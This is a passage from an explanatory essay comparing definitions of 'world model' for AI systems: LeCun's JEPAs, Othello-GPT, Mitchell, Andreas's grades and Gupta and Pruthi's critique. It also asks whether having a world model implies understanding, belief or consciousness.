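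Second, Dubois claims that a series of small steps leads from language models to LeCun's JEPAs. A network could predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state, and finally the embedding of what follows an action. The first three steps can use ordinary text, and he estimates that there are about 10¹³ tokens of it. The last step needs records of an observation, an action and the next observation, and he estimates that there are about 10⁹ of these, ten thousand times fewer.

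*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) brings the two ends of this series closer together by showing that next-token training already has the form of a JEPA. Let h be the activation after some text, w the output vector of the token that really comes next, and v the output vector of each token in the vocabulary in turn. The quantity that training minimises is

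loss = −h·w + log(sum of exp(h·v) over all v)

The first term pulls the activation towards the vector of the next token, much as a JEPA pulls its prediction towards the embedding of the next observation. The second term prevents collapse, because if every token had the same vector, all tokens would be equally probable and the loss would stay high.

But a text and its continuation share the author's wording and style as well as a subject. The paper therefore predicts that next-token training will use some of the network's capacity for style, though its argument is heuristic and not a proof. The formula also includes no action by an agent in the world, so a language model could minimise this loss perfectly and still not meet LeCun's definition.

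### The definitions applied to the same cases

In the table below, the look-up table lists the next board for every sequence of moves in noughts and crosses. The word embeddings are fixed vectors like those of Word2Vec. The language model reads a story about where people put things. The video model responds to a user's movements, as Genie 3 does. The person forgets new events within minutes, as Henry Molaison did. The entries apply each definition as worded, so they sometimes differ from its author's verdict.

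| Definition | Look-up table | Word embeddings | Othello-GPT | Language model, one conversation | Same model with memory file | Interactive video model | Person with amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | No | Basic definition only | Yes | Locally | Locally | Unknown | Presumably |
| Yildirim and Paul | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Yes |
| LeCun | Yes | No | Partly | In text | In text | Yes | Yes |
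| Mitchell | No | No | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dubois | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record that outlasts the session | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Andreas's grades | Look-up table | Map | Roughly an orrery | Roughly an orrery | Roughly an orrery | Unclear | Simulator |

The look-up table fits LeCun's formula because it takes a state and an action and returns the next state. LeCun wants a model that also works in new situations, but the formula doesn't require this. Millière and Buckner describe a more extreme case, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that converses intelligently by searching a database of every possible exchange. No test of its conversation could reveal that it works this way. A definition can exclude such machines by setting conditions on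 what happens inside them, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do, or by requiring compression, as Mitchell does.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition admits some very small world models, such as the neuron that tracked the mood of Amazon reviews, which contains a single number. In another respect the definition is too strict. Suppose the input for a word is a list with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. A weighted sum of this list can give every city its correct latitude, by using 38 as the weight for "Athens" and 60 for "Oslo". Because an equally simple function of the input always exists, a map of cities with one-word names would never count as learned. The definition could avoid this by requiring the function to work for cities that researchers left out when they fitted it. A weighted sum of the input would then fail, because it would have no weight for the missing city.

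Mitchell's definition may exclude too much of what people know. A taxi driver's memory of the street layout contains no causes, yet most people would call it a model of the city. The requirement that a record outlast the session excludes the person with amnesia. It is also the only requirement whose result changes when the language model gains a memory file, so a text file that anyone could open would count for more than everything the person knows about cups, kitchens and other people.

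Andreas's grades avoid these all-or-nothing results, but they put different abilities on a single scale. A single grade can't describe an interactive video model that can show what would happen if the user turned left, as a simulator would, but then leaves out a tree that has been out of sight for two minutes.

### Disputes about the word and disputes about fact

A dispute may be only about a word if it would continue after both sides accepted the result of every relevant experiment. For example, two people can agree about everything the robot vacuum cleaner does and still disagree about whether its floor plan is a world model.

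The dispute over Othello-GPT is partly factual, because experiments can show whether the network computes the state of the board with one general method or many local rules. But whether a network that uses local rules can have a world model depends on how the term is defined. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many networks may combine a world model with rules of thumb, in which case the world model would explain only part of what a network does.

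Dubois and LeCun disagree about whether a language model is a kind of world model, but Dubois concedes that current language models fall short of LeCun's goal, a system that plans with predictions in embedding space. Their remaining disagreement is about how researchers will build such systems. Dubois expects them to modify language models step by step, while LeCun expects that they will have to start from a different design.

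Some disputes would remain even if researchers replaced the term "world model" and agreed on every experimental result. For example, philosophers may accept all the same measurements but disagree about whether an activation represents Reno or only what people write about Reno, because they have different theories of representation.

### Naming what the model is of

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suggests asking which questions a model should be able to answer, how easily the system can get the answers, and how well the model should let the system adapt to new situations. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to robots in *Physically Viable World Models*. They want a world model to represent the physical structure that determines the results of actions, so that it can answer particular questions about interventions.

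The most useful definition combines this approach with a minimal condition. A system has a world model of a domain if a simple method can read the domain's state from the system's internal representations, the state is harder to read from the input, and changing those representations changes the system's behavior in the expected way. Anyone who claims that a system has a world model should also specify the domain, the questions the world model can be used to answer, how coherent it is, and how long its record of the current state lasts.

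For example, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games has a model of the board in standard Othello. The model represents the contents of each square and lets the network find the legal moves. The network's predictions stay almost entirely legal after unusual moves, and the board model lasts as long as the network receives the list of moves. This description does not suggest that the network could play on a larger board or explain a good strategy. The claim that a model can predict the effects of actions would need separate evidence, and we already have the word "simulator" for a model with that ability.

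Such descriptions are less convenient than a yes or no, and they don't always rank systems, since one may answer more questions while another has a longer memory. Researchers could also define the domain so narrowly that almost any network would pass, for instance as the first three moves of Othello. To prevent this, they should choose the domain before the experiment and include cases that differ from the training data.

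If a network has a world model in this sense, researchers can use it to explain an error by checking whether the internal state was wrong or the network misused a correct one, and they may be able to correct the output by editing the state. If the world model is coherent, the network's answers should also stay the same when the wording changes or the same situation is reached by an unusual route. If the world model contains a transition function, a planner can use it to compare actions.

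### Why a world model is not yet understanding

People often conclude that a language model with a world model also understands the world. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng argues that language models understand the world to some extent because they build sufficiently complex models of it, though he adds that there is no widely accepted scientific test for understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) reject this inference in *Beyond World Models*. They take a world model to be an internal record of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and describe three cases in which such a record falls short of human understanding.

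The first is Douglas Hofstadter's imagined computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and pushes the first. The dominoes are arranged so that a particular row falls if any of the possible divisors tested divides 641. That row never falls. An observer whose model tracks every domino can explain this only by saying that the neighbouring dominoes never fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't the state of any domino.

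The second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that a reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi's example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof considers all positive whole numbers x, y and z with x² + 4yz = 13. There are three such triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z pairs the first two and leaves the third unchanged, so 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2². For any such prime, a cleverly chosen second pairing shows that the number of triples is odd, so the swap must leave at least one unchanged. A system could verify all this without being able to say which step contains the main idea, or why anyone would think of these triples.

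The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons occupy only certain orbits and jump between them. Someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a person must know which problem a theory was meant to solve to understand it as a solution.

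One could reply that a world model might include richer states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers may add any state they like, no failure of understanding could count against the world-model approach. A reviewer of their paper for the AAAI conference called this argument circular, saying that their narrow definition excludes the knowledge they find missing. Gupta and Pruthi responded that they had used the same level of abstraction as earlier research in each domain.

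The reviewer has the better argument about the dominoes. The claim that a network represents "the number is prime" is testable, because researchers can decide in advance to look for that state in its activations and then edit it. Compression also favours such a state, because a compact model can use it to predict which row will fall without simulating every domino. The example is therefore a good objection to models that track only individual objects, but a weaker one to the kind of model Mitchell describes.

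The other two cases are harder to answer in this way. Bohr's reason for proposing the jumps is a fact about physics in 1913, so even a complete model of the atom would not contain it. To understand that reason, a system would also need a model of what physicists were trying to explain, and the ability to connect the two. The same reviewer noted that the three cases show at most that a world model isn't sufficient for understanding. None is an example of understanding without a world model, so having one might still be necessary. Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

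### Belief and consciousness

A system can represent something without believing it. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, though they no longer believe it is. A language model that reads a story about Carla's cup may represent both that someone has secretly replaced her coffee with tea and that Carla thinks the cup contains coffee. It doesn't follow that the model believes either, since the cup is fictional.

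Beliefs also normally work together with desires. Anna's belief that her keys are in the drawer makes her open the drawer because she wants to leave the house. Othello-GPT represents the board, but its training gave it no reason to prefer winning. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they treat as a separate question whether the models have the kind of beliefs and desires that people use to make complex plans.

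Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul, go further and deny that a language model knows anything. They write that a map doesn't know the way home, because it is a tool and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. They also argue that prediction alone isn't enough to understand causes. For example, someone who sees green, yellow and red light on a wall in a regular order can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces it, or what would make the sequence stop.

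The comparison with a map is a good objection to inferring knowledge from structure alone. But a paper map does nothing by itself, whereas Othello-GPT's later layers use the model's representation of the board to compute a move. The traffic light example shows that watching a sequence isn't enough, but many language models are now also trained on records of actions and their results. Neither reply shows that a language model is an agent with purposes of its own, so Goddu and colleagues could accept both and still deny that it knows anything.

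Having a world model does not imply consciousness either, because none of the definitions in the table mentions experience. A weather forecasting program represents the state of the atmosphere, calculates how it will change, and can show what would happen if the sea were two degrees warmer, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. Some people with damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision can point to objects they say they can't see. Researchers disagree about whether these patients have some faint visual experience, but the cases suggest that information about the world can guide behaviour without clear awareness of it.

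Some theories of consciousness give internal models a central role, for example by requiring that a conscious system include itself in its model of the world. Someone who accepts such a theory could count a world model as part of the evidence that a system is conscious. They would still have to show that the system models itself as the theory requires, and defend the theory against its rivals.
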